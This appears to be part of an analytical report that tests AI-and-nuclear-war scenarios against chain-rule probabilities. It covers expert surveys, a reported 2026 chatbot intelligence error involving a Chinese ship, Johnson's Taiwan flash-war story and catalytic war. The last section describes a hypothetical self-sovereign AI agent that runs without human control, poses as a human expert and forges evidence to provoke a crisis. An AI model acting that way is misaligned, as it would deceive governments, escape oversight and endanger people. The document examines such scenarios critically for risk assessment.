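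One possible reason is that experimenters ask participants to pay attention to everything. Outside the laboratory, a vivid message may have more influence because people notice it and ignore the dull one. Taylor and Thompson raised this possibility, and it fits nuclear scenarios fairly well. Many more people will watch a film about an AI war than read a technical report on early-warning radar. The film could then have a large influence on public debate even if it was no more convincing than the report to people who gave both their full attention.

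Allen and Preiss (1997) combined 15 studies in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories. In *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, a meta-analysis of research on health messages, Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do.

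If this carries over to nuclear war, a flash-war story may persuade readers to support a treaty without changing their estimate of the risk. But the comparison is imperfect, because a doctor can weigh a patient's story against a death rate from thousands of cases, and no such rate exists for nuclear wars. A vivid story may have more influence when there is no statistic to weigh it against.

### Does expert worry follow the news?

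Scoblic surveyed nuclear experts in 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and received 50 replies. Russia was a top concern at the time for 78 percent of respondents, but only 24 percent expected it to be one in 2043.

We would expect this pattern if experts worry most about whatever is in the news, but also if they were judging the risks sensibly. Russia was fighting a large war and making nuclear threats in 2023, and much could change by 2043, including the government in Moscow and the size of China's arsenal. The survey measured concern rather than probability, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall was a mistake.

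Nuclear terrorism featured very little in the survey, although it had once dominated discussions of nuclear danger. In 2005, less than four years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the office of US Senator Richard Lugar polled security experts. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world by 2015 at 29 percent, and most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out.

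No nuclear attack took place by 2015, but that doesn't prove the experts wrong, because an event with a 29 percent probability usually doesn't happen. Worrying less afterwards wasn't irrational either, since governments had spent the intervening years securing or removing nuclear material that terrorists might have stolen. But terrorists did not lose all interest in nuclear weapons when news coverage declined, so it is at least suspicious that nuclear terrorism had nearly disappeared from a list of dangers two decades later.

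A better test would be to ask the same experts for the same probability every few months through several crises. If estimates jumped after every incident and drifted back without any new information, availability would be a good explanation. A one-off survey cannot distinguish that pattern from ordinary learning.

Scoblic cites polls from 2022 in which roughly three-quarters of Americans feared that the war in Ukraine would lead to a Russian nuclear strike on the United States. He thinks such fears may have been overstated and compares them with the Metaculus forecast, which put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine below 0.5 percent. But the polls measured fear rather than estimates of likelihood, and a person can fear an event while thinking it has only a 1 percent chance of happening.

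### The case that people neglect nuclear danger

In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, the political scientist Rendall (2022) argues that neglecting the danger is the more serious error. Nuclear war is rare and extremely destructive, like an asteroid impact or a severe pandemic, and people tend to underrate disasters they have not experienced. Most people are too young to remember Hiroshima. In a 2019 survey, about a quarter of young Russians could not name a single time anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

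His comparison of asteroids and plane crashes shows how availability could cause this. By the estimates he cites, an average American was about as likely to die from an asteroid impact as in a plane crash. Crashes are much more likely to happen, but an asteroid could kill a large part of humanity at once. People see plane crashes as the greater threat because crashes happen often enough to be remembered.

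A long run of good luck can have a similar effect. NASA officials grew more relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Rendall worries that people treat each peaceful year as proof that deterrence is safe. A peaceful year is only weak evidence of safety, because even if the annual risk of nuclear war were 1 percent, 99 years in 100 would pass without one.

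He thinks the true figure is probably nearer to one in a hundred than one in a million. The formula for several independent routes to one event also works for n years with the same annual probability p:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An annual risk of 1 percent adds up to about a 40 percent chance of nuclear war over 50 years. Rendall concludes from this kind of reasoning that nuclear war is bound to happen eventually unless something important changes, though he accepts that radical changes in international relations could prevent it. If the annual risk instead began at 1 percent and halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18 percent.

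People may also fail to take in the scale of the harm. Rendall cites an experiment in which people treated one war as only twice as large as another, though it killed eight times as many people. If the same pattern held for larger numbers, a war that killed a thousand times as many people would seem only ten times as bad. The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied this numbness to large numbers for decades. He and Lin apply the psychology of neglect to the present debate in *AI doesn't need "superintelligence" or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (October 2026).

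However, Rendall's survey evidence does not show that people think nuclear war is unlikely. In two online surveys from 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. In the 1980s, 44 percent of students surveyed at the University of New Hampshire thought the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was at least 50 percent. A 50 percent chance over 15 years implies an annual risk of about 4.5 percent, well above Rendall's rough figure.

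Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* that people often say "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea, so the 2018 average may include many such answers. Even so, the surveys are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has simply forgotten about nuclear weapons.

The surveys show more clearly that people can believe nuclear war is a danger without treating it as a priority. More than half of the New Hampshire students took part in social and political causes, but only 12 percent were involved in any directly related to nuclear war. When researchers asked other Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. Similarly, many Americans feared a Russian strike in 2022, but by the middle of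 the year they named inflation as the most serious national problem by a wide margin.

Rendall also gives reasons for this that are unrelated to errors of memory. Today's nuclear states enjoy whatever protection deterrence provides, while later generations will suffer much of the expected harm if it eventually fails. Each government therefore has an incentive to leave the problem to the next one, even if it estimates the danger accurately.

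People can therefore both exaggerate nuclear danger and neglect it. The same person may overestimate the danger when a pollster asks, especially during a crisis, and then do nothing about it for the next ten years. Frightening stories seem unlikely to reduce this neglect, because the people in these surveys already expected the worst.

### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

An incident in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, gave the debate about AI and nuclear war a memorable real example. An intelligence report falsely warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN report by Lillis and Cohen (2026), made the incident public on 18 September.

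*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report in the standard format, so it looked like any other report as it circulated within the military.

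Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, US forces had not yet taken any action on the water, and the ship continued its voyage.

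CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war". CNN itself wrote more cautiously that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked becoming an armed conflict. Other outlets put the stronger version in their headlines. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), published on the technology site Engadget, attributed the claim to a report, but the accompanying summary described the planned boarding as a near "attack". Biddle (2026) went furthest, writing in *The Intercept* article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China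 War* that the incident could have led to human extinction.

The path from a chatbot's error to extinction has at least eight steps:

| Step | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot wrongly concludes that a ship is carrying nuclear components | Yes, according to CNN's sources |
| An analyst circulates the conclusion as a standard intelligence report | Yes, according to CNN's sources |
| Aircraft take off and armed personnel prepare to board | Yes, according to CNN's sources |
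| US forces board the ship | No |
| The boarding leads to fighting between US and Chinese forces | No |
| The fighting grows into a war | No |
| One side uses nuclear weapons | No |
| The nuclear war causes human extinction | No |

If CNN's sources are right, the incident is strong evidence about the first three steps. A false statement from a chatbot passed through an intelligence system and set armed forces in motion, which many people might have dismissed as far-fetched a few years earlier. The incident provides almost no evidence about the last four steps. Readers have to supply those from what they already believe about China and nuclear war, and the story's real beginning can make the imagined ending seem more real.

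According to The Maritime Executive, boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. But earlier confrontations between the United States and China offer some guide to what might have happened next. In 1993 the United States alleged that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy followed it for weeks. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, a mistake that Washington blamed on faulty maps. In 2001 a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. China protested angrily each time, but none of the three incidents led to fighting.

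All three incidents ended peacefully, so it is unreasonable to assume that a boarding would have led to war, but the risk was not necessarily negligible. If each incident had carried a one-in-three chance of war, all three would still have ended peacefully about 30 percent of the time. China's military was also much weaker then, so a modern crisis could develop differently.

How reassuring the cancellation is depends on why officials looked at the intelligence again. If someone checks the original evidence before every boarding, the system worked as it should and would probably catch most similar mistakes, but if one official happened to ask a good question, the next false report might get through. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for checking AI output. Both suggest the problem goes beyond one careless analyst.

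The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not immediately reply either, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP article published in The Straits Times. *Global Times* published reactions from Chinese academics, including Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned about putting speed ahead of verification.

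Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter referred to a "potential AI-hallucination" and cited public reporting. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish what had happened.

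The amount of coverage can therefore be misleading. Repetition made the incident easier to remember, and someone who saw the story on five websites and then heard about the senators' letter might feel that the evidence was piling up. But both the stories and the letter went back to the same CNN report and its four anonymous sources.

Even a fully confirmed account would not show how often this happens, which is the number an estimate of risk needs most. One false report among a hundred AI-assisted reports would be much more alarming than one among a million. An inspector general with full access could count how many AI-assisted reports the military circulates, how many contain serious errors, and how many of those errors someone catches before forces begin to move.

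## How likely is a published flash-war story once its steps are multiplied?

A flash-war story with seven essential steps has about an 8 percent chance of coming true if each step is 70 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. If each step is 50 percent likely, the chance is below 1 percent. These probabilities are hard to choose because authors usually explain why each step could happen but offer little evidence of how often it would.

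*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) uses a story of a "flash war" over Taiwan in 2030 as an illustration, not a forecast. The story is well suited to step-by-step analysis because almost every move has a clock time.

### From a sunken drone to a nuclear exchange

At 06:30 a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel gathering intelligence in Taiwan's waters, and sinks it. Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations worsen the crisis, and by 06:50 it has passed the point at which Beijing had planned to act. By 07:15 hackers are attacking US and Taiwanese military networks, and Chinese mobile nuclear launchers are on the move. An American AI system recommends a show of force at 07:20. Five minutes later the White House authorises an autonomous bomber to fly over the strait.

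At 07:35 China's AI system reports a rise in American military communications. It then warns of a possible US strike and at 07:45 advises a limited conventional attack on US bases such as Guam. Chinese military leaders approve it at 07:50. At 07:55, 85 minutes after the collision, the American system warns Washington and recommends a limited nuclear strike to make Beijing stop. Johnson's next sentence describes the aftermath of a nuclear exchange, with millions dead.

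The plot is very similar to that of *The Machine Beneath*, in which a collision at sea also leads two AI systems to misread each other. Reading both stories therefore does not give someone two independent reasons to expect such a war.

Without its details, Johnson's story has seven steps:

1. Both countries connect AI advisers to their NC3.
2. An incident occurs at sea or in the air near Taiwan.
3. The incident passes Beijing's threshold for military action.
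4. Washington sends a bomber as a show of force.
5. The Chinese AI system treats this as preparation for a strike and advises China to strike first.
6. Chinese leaders agree.
7. US leaders order the use of nuclear weapons.

Each step needs a conditional probability, and if all seven have the same value, the chain rule reduces to a seventh power. The three values below are illustrations, not estimates:

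0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, or 48 percent

0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percent

Even a reader who finds every step very likely, at 90 percent, should expect the chain to break slightly more often than not.

Giving every step the same probability is convenient but unrealistic, and a single doubtful step can matter more than all the others. If six steps each have a 90 percent chance and the seventh has a 1 percent chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.5 percent. If the other six were certain, the probability would still be only 1 percent.

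### Which steps carry the most doubt?

The incident and the show of force are the easiest steps to believe. Chinese, Taiwanese and American forces operate close together around Taiwan, and the United States has flown bombers as a show of force before. In November 2013, days after China declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea, the United States flew two B-52s through it without notifying Beijing. China said it had monitored the flight, and it took no military action. This precedent makes Johnson's bomber more believable but the next step less so, because Beijing did not treat the B-52s as the start of an attack.

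Beijing's threshold is more doubtful, because nobody dies in Johnson's collision and governments have usually treated the loss of an uncrewed vehicle as a minor matter. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone, and China returned it within days. After Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump approved strikes but called them off, saying the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

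Johnson makes the collision more dangerous by adding the deepfakes and a visit by American officials to Taipei the day before. Both would raise the probability, but Johnson never specifies the threshold, so readers can't judge how close events come to it.

Johnson assumes that both countries adopt AI advisers. In the story, the worsening crisis leads the United States to deploy its system before testing is complete, and China introduces a similar one for fear of losing its edge. That could happen, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly because they have to fit it into their training, doctrine and routines.

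Johnson's account of the American system also has a gap. Its designers meant it to help with logistics, cyber operations, space and energy, which Johnson calls "non-lethal areas", but by 07:55 it is recommending a nuclear strike. Somebody must have given it a much larger role, and a full estimate would need to include that decision as a step.

Chinese leaders then take five minutes to approve an attack on US territory. The main reason to expect this is that people tend to defer to machines. *'Artificial Escalation'*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay about the film of the same name, argues that people under stress are unlikely to overrule a system whose reasoning they can't follow, but it offers no data on how often they would defer.

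The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is mixed evidence. Commanders acted on a chatbot's mistake, but officials caught it in time, presumably because they had more than five minutes to do so.

The nuclear order is the weakest part of the story, since Johnson gives it no scene, time or explanation. China has attacked with conventional weapons only, so the American president would be using nuclear weapons first, against a country that could retaliate with its own. US policy does not rule this out. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war between great powers. Plans for limited nuclear strikes make such an order feasible, but a president would also have conventional ways to respond, and Johnson does not explain why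 the president would reject them.

The seven steps also end at the first use of nuclear weapons. For an exchange to follow, China would also have to decide to respond with its own.

### What would a promise of human control prevent?

The American and Chinese governments have said several times that people must stay in charge. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China had previously resisted a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, but the official Chinese summary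 of the meeting also stated the need for human control.

Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026. After they met in Washington in September, the Chinese government stated that "AI must be kept under human control", and the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them.

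Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Perry World House adds that governments have disavowed AI launch decisions fairly easily but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

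Johnson's war could still happen even if both governments kept these promises, because people authorise the bomber flight and the attack on US bases, and leaders in both capitals authorise the nuclear exchange. The fictional investigators find it reassuring that neither side used "fully autonomous" weapons.

The promises matter more for stories in which a machine attacks on its own. In one from Johnson's article, also set in 2030, a swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its commanders and attacks an American aircraft carrier without human approval. A rule like the one Bessent described would forbid that attack if China applied it to drones that had lost contact.

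To make the seven-step story less likely, an agreement would have to cover advice as well as decisions. It could bar AI systems from recommending nuclear use, or require officers to check an AI warning against the original data before passing it on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues more generally that states must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

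### Missiles take time to arrive

Another objection to flash-war stories is that software can speed up advice without shortening a missile's flight. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the continental United States. A leader gains little by responding before impact unless the strike would destroy the ability to respond. American submarines at sea would survive an attack on Guam, so the president could wait for the missiles to land, confirm that they were conventional and then decide how to respond. Waiting also gives other sensors time to expose a false alarm, and better AI could help by comparing their readings more quickly.

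The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which have no comparable flight time. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from US and Chinese security experts that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government with only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A president who thinks the command network is failing may not feel able to wait, even if no missile is in the air. However, the decision to order a nuclear strike is separate from the decision about who is responsible for a cyberattack, and could still take longer.

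Johnson's ending also does not depend on speed. The American system recommends a nuclear strike to force Beijing to stop its offensive, and that reason would be no better or worse six hours later. A slower decision would make the war less of a flash war, but the nuclear strike could still happen. It would probably be less likely, because officials would have time to check the advice and contact Beijing.

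### How far can reasonable readers disagree?

Suppose two people estimate the probability that Johnson's seven steps happen by the end of 2039. The values in this table are invented, but each column is a set of views that someone could reasonably hold:

| Step, given the earlier ones | Sceptical reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries connect AI advisers to NC3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| An incident occurs near Taiwan | 0.9 | 0.95 |
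| It passes Beijing's threshold | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Washington sends a bomber | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The Chinese system advises a first strike | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chinese leaders agree | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| US leaders order nuclear use | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **All seven steps** | **0.04%** | **2.3%** |

The two readers' estimates differ by at most a factor of three on any single step, but their totals differ by a factor of 60. Beijing's threshold, the Chinese leaders' approval and the American nuclear order together account for almost a factor of 19. Debating whether Washington would send a bomber would do little to narrow the gap.

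Multiplication does not settle how dangerous the story is, but it does show the readers where they disagree. It also exposes a common mistake. Someone who thought the whole story had a 30 percent chance would need an average of about 84 percent per step, including for the president's order to use nuclear weapons. Few people who looked at that step on its own would put it so high. (The average here is a geometric mean, the single value that gives 30 percent when multiplied by itself seven times.)

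The values also depend on one another, which makes conditional probabilities hard to judge. For instance, Chinese leaders are more likely to believe a warning of attack in a crisis severe enough to pass Beijing's threshold.

### Essential steps and ornament

Johnson's story contains many details besides the seven steps. One way to tell whether a detail is essential is to remove it and see whether the ending still follows. The Chinese leaders' approval is essential because the attack on US bases would not happen without it. The patrol boat is not, since a collision between two aircraft could start the same crisis. The names of the AI systems and the exact times are also inessential.

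Some of the story's incidental details are wrong. Johnson has President Lai win an election in early 2030 that gives Taiwan's pro-independence party a fourth term. Taiwan elects a president every four years and last did so in January 2024, so the next two elections are due in 2028 and 2032. Lai Ching-te, who won in 2024, could still be president in 2030 if he wins again in 2028, since the constitution allows two consecutive terms. That victory would give his party its fourth term in a row.

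The story's conflicting dates are a bigger problem. Johnson first has leaders authorise the nuclear exchange on 12 December 2030, but then puts the collision on 14 June and has the whole war unfold within hours. The story therefore can't come true exactly as written.

Even a consistent date would make the literal story extremely improbable. If the seven steps had an 8 percent chance of happening during the 2030s, and any day in the decade was equally likely, the chance of their happening on one particular day would be about 1 in 44,000. It would be silly to dismiss Johnson's warning for this reason, because the story would still have been right about the danger if the same war happened a day later.

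A fair estimate therefore covers a class of similar stories. For Johnson's flash war, the class might be all stories in which, by the end of 2039, the United States or China uses nuclear weapons against the other after leaders act on mistaken advice from an AI system. The estimate then doesn't depend on which boat, date or president Johnson chose. An error about Taiwan's election calendar may suggest how carefully someone checked the story, but it isn't evidence of how leaders respond to an AI warning.

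The calculation depends heavily on how the class is defined. In Johnson's other story, China invades Taiwan, the drone swarm attacks the carrier, and an American bomber strikes a base for Chinese nuclear-armed submarines. China then attacks US bases and sets off a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific near Hawaii. No AI adviser recommends that explosion, so the story falls outside the class. It would belong to a wider class of nuclear wars over Taiwan in which AI played any important part. That wider class must be at least as probable, but the seven-step calculation covers only part of it.

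It would be misleading to use the detailed story to make readers feel that war is likely, then switch without notice to the broader claim that something similar could happen. The broader claim may well be more probable, but it needs evidence about incidents, AI advice and leaders' decisions in general, rather than a convincing account of one patrol boat.

### Footnotes in *Artificial Escalation*

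The short film *Artificial Escalation* (2023) is about a similar war in 2032. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation*, a backstory published by the non-profit group behind the film, gives a detailed timeline with notes and references. The central chain has about ten steps:

1. The United States and China connect AI advisers to their nuclear command systems.
2. A Chinese drone strays into Taiwanese airspace, and Taiwan shoots it down.
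3. China responds with an experimental AI cyberweapon.
4. The cyberweapon gets into the US nuclear command system.
5. The AI systems on both sides raise alert levels in response to each other.
6. Chinese commanders order underwater drones to move closer to American submarines.
7. One of the drones destroys itself and sinks a submarine.
8. The US president approves the sabotage of Chinese nuclear missiles.
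9. Taiwan fires conventional cruise missiles at China.
10. China mistakes these for part of a nuclear first strike and launches its own missiles.

The Chinese launch comes about an hour and a half after the drone strays off course. With the same illustrative values as before, ten steps have a combined probability of 35 percent at 0.9 each, 2.8 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.5. The film's backstory explains the path to nuclear war much more fully than Johnson does, which may make it more convincing. But the explanation is mostly extra events, each of which might not happen.

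The notes can also make the story look better supported than it is. One explains that the American program to join all the armed forces' sensors and commanders in a single network is real. Another, beside the passage on sabotaging Chinese missiles, cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Stuxnet is good evidence that a cyberattack can damage well-protected machinery. But the story also depends on a president choosing sabotage after losing a submarine, and on China seeing the sabotage as the start of a nuclear attack, and Stuxnet is not evidence for either.

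A few notes come closer to supporting a link. One cites a 2022 study suggesting that military strategists are less forgiving of an opponent's AI errors than of human ones. If so, a malfunctioning Chinese drone might provoke a harsher response when people know AI controls it. This justifies raising the probability of the second step somewhat, though the study could not supply a figure for it.

In the film's backstory, American and Chinese officers try to contact each other but have no reliable channel because their governments failed to set one up. That assumption may already be out of date. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This makes the complete silence in the film less likely, but only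 if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What the 2022 forecasts covered

The backstory directs readers to a set of forecasts for "some of the ingredients of this scenario". They come from Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a joint project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The think tank imagined worst-case scenarios and worked out which trends would have to come together to produce them. A team of Metaculus forecasters with excellent track records then answered questions about those trends. The table gives their median forecasts:

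| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| US builds a neural network into its NC3 by 2028, and this is public by 2038 | 20% |
| China does the same | 15% |
| US and Chinese forces have an air or sea incident with military casualties before 2028 | 19% |
| China takes military action in contested territory before 2028, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| China abandons its "no first use" nuclear policy by 2028 | 5% |
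| China carries out a nuclear test explosion by 2028 | 8% |
| US fields an armed uncrewed naval vessel | Median date September 2025 |
| China fields an armed uncrewed naval vessel | Median date May 2026 |

The figures for neural networks are easy to misread. The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to build one into its NC3, yet gave China the lower number, because the question also required the public to find out. One forecaster put the chance of American integration at 60 percent and the chance of its becoming public at 35 percent. For China, the same person's figures were 70 and 15 percent:

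United States: 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21, or 21 percent

China: 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105, or about 11 percent

Johnson's first step requires integration in both countries, whether or not anyone finds out. This forecaster's estimates imply a 30 to 60 percent chance of that by 2028, depending on how closely the two countries' decisions are linked. But the question included any AI that was an essential part of the system, even for fairly modest uses such as removing noise from a signal, which is very different from advising a president to use nuclear weapons. The forecasts also date from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what people who know about today's AI would expect.

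Johnson's collision would not count as an incident under the 19 percent forecast, because it involves a Taiwanese boat and an uncrewed Chinese vessel, with no American forces and no military casualties. The probability of an incident that would satisfy Johnson's second step is therefore much higher than 19 percent.

In the film, China drops its "no first use" policy before the war. The 5 percent forecast for that change does not cap the probability of the whole story under the conjunction rule, because the forecast covers only the period to 2028 and the film's war takes place in 2032. The story may not need the policy change either. China launches because it believes that a nuclear attack is already under way, and a government could do that while still promising never to use nuclear weapons first. The story does depend on China's decision to launch on warning, before any warhead has landed,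 and the forecasters were not asked about that decision.

Most of the forecasts can't be scored yet, because their deadlines fall at the start of 2028 and the answers on neural networks may not be known until 2038. The median dates for armed uncrewed vessels have passed, but there seems to be no published account of how those questions turned out. Even if there were, a single surprising result would not show that the forecasters were wrong.

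Writing the questions was useful in itself because it made the team define each event precisely. This was difficult even for past events. The forecasters debated at length whether a deadly clash between Chinese and Indian troops in 2020 would have met their definition, since it was unclear from public information whether China had crossed the line of control. Johnson's third step would be far harder to judge, because nobody outside the Chinese leadership would know whether an incident had passed Beijing's threshold.

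None of the questions asked what would happen after one of the other events. A question that tested a link might read, "If an incident kills American or Chinese military personnel, will either country attack the other's territory within 30 days?" Forecasters could give a probability today, but they could test it only if an incident happened, and a single incident would give them only one result.

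## What has to happen before a faked warning leads to nuclear use?

A faked warning leads to nuclear use only if it reaches a channel that leaders trust, survives checking and sets off a response that grows into a nuclear attack. Spoofing scenarios usually describe the deception in some detail and the later steps in much less. Several end with a raised alert or a worse crisis, not with nuclear war.

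### Who would start someone else's war?

Many Cold War strategists thought catalytic war unlikely. A small nuclear power that tried to set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other could expect to be destroyed if its plot was discovered, and it might not survive the superpowers' war even if the plot stayed secret.

Johnson (2021) argues in *'Catalytic Nuclear War' in the Age of Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* that this objection is weaker today. Terrorists with apocalyptic aims may not care about retaliation, and forgery is easier for them than building or stealing a nuclear weapon. He concedes in a note that attacking NC3 itself would take a high level of expertise that less sophisticated groups lack, but he expects AI to reduce the expertise needed.

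Johnson illustrates the danger with four short stories about unnamed states. In the first, a non-state group carries out a cyber operation that two rivals blame on each other. In the second, a group floods the internet with false evidence that one side is moving its mobile nuclear missiles. In the third, a proxy force flies a swarm of small drones over a country, which takes them as a sign that a stronger rival is about to attack. In the fourth, hired hackers plant a fabricated video of one state's commanders plotting a first strike, and a rival's intelligence systems pick it up. In all four, Johnson assumes that a crisis or period of tension has already begun, that the two sides have unequal information and that the operation is technically feasible.

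In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026), the third party is a "self-sovereign" AI agent, meaning one that earns enough to pay for its own computing and can keep running without human involvement. If two nuclear-armed states were about to regulate the computers it ran on, a crisis between them might be useful to it, even if it did not aim to start a nuclear war. It could pay militias to start violence on a disputed border, or forge messages between the two governments.

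In Panda's most detailed case, the agent poses online as a human expert on one country's missiles and builds an excellent record. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base. The rival's intelligence analysts take the evidence seriously because the source has never been wrong.

Johnson's terrorists might want a nuclear war but lack the skill to start one. Panda's agent might be skilled enough, but an agent seeking more computing power would have a good reason to avoid a war that would destroy data centres and power stations. It could still cause one by misjudging how far a crisis would go.

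### Seven links

The full chain from a deception to nuclear use has about seven links:

1. Someone tries to deceive a nuclear-armed state.
2. A crisis is already under way.
3. The false signal reaches a channel that officials trust.
4. It survives comparison with other sensors and checks by people.
5. Leaders raise the alert level of their forces or order a strike.
6. The opponent answers in kind.
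7. One side uses a nuclear weapon.

Johnson writes that a threat assessment must include the likelihood that a third party can carry out the deception and that it then leads to escalation. He gives no figure for either. An analyst would also need the probability that escalation ends in nuclear use.

Johnson and Panda both acknowledge that the chain could break at the fourth link. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version of his article, Johnson accepts that defensive software might expose the false evidence about missile movements in time. The accused government might also convince its rival through back channels that the story was false. Panda notes that his false expert succeeds only if the target is not using AI agents of similar ability to check what it reads. That is a lot to assume about a nuclear-armed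 state with its own satellites. But AI can also add errors, as it did in the false report about a Chinese ship that officials caught on review in spring 2026.

In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry said the report was fiction. Johnson presents the incident as a modern version of catalytic war that shows how much damage false information could do. It is good evidence that even a crude fake can fool a senior official, but Israel and Pakistan were not in a crisis with each other, and Asif responded only on Twitter.

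### When a raised alert stands in for nuclear war

Panda's title refers to nuclear war, but the story of the false expert ends when the deceived country "moves its posture up a rung". Most of the other stories also stop early:

| Story | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| Johnson: cyber operation blamed on a rival | A pre-emptive attack and "catalytic war" |
| Johnson: false evidence of missile movements | One side escalates, with a pre-emptive military strike in the shorter version |
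| Johnson: drones flown by a proxy | Pressure to strike first |
| Johnson: fabricated video of commanders | Both sides escalate |
| Panda: militias paid to start violence | A major conflict or crisis |
| Panda: false expert | A higher alert level |
| Panda: threat to the agent's computers | A deliberately created crisis |
| Panda: allies call on a nuclear-armed protector | A conflict |

None of these stories describes anyone using a nuclear weapon. Johnson's first comes closest, since "catalytic war" may mean a nuclear one.

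Donald Kobe's 1962 theory of catalytic war covered only nuclear war. Johnson's definition also covers a third party that increases "the scope or intensity of a situation", and Panda's includes an existing crisis that gets worse, so both can apply when no nuclear weapon is used. These broader definitions are reasonable for studying how outsiders might interfere in a crisis. They become misleading if a reader is persuaded that a raised alert is likely and later remembers the conclusion as being about nuclear war.

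Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a fake sent during a crisis has a 30 percent chance of reaching a trusted channel and then a 20 percent chance of surviving the checks, and that leaders who believe it raise their alert level half the time:

P(raised alert) = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percent

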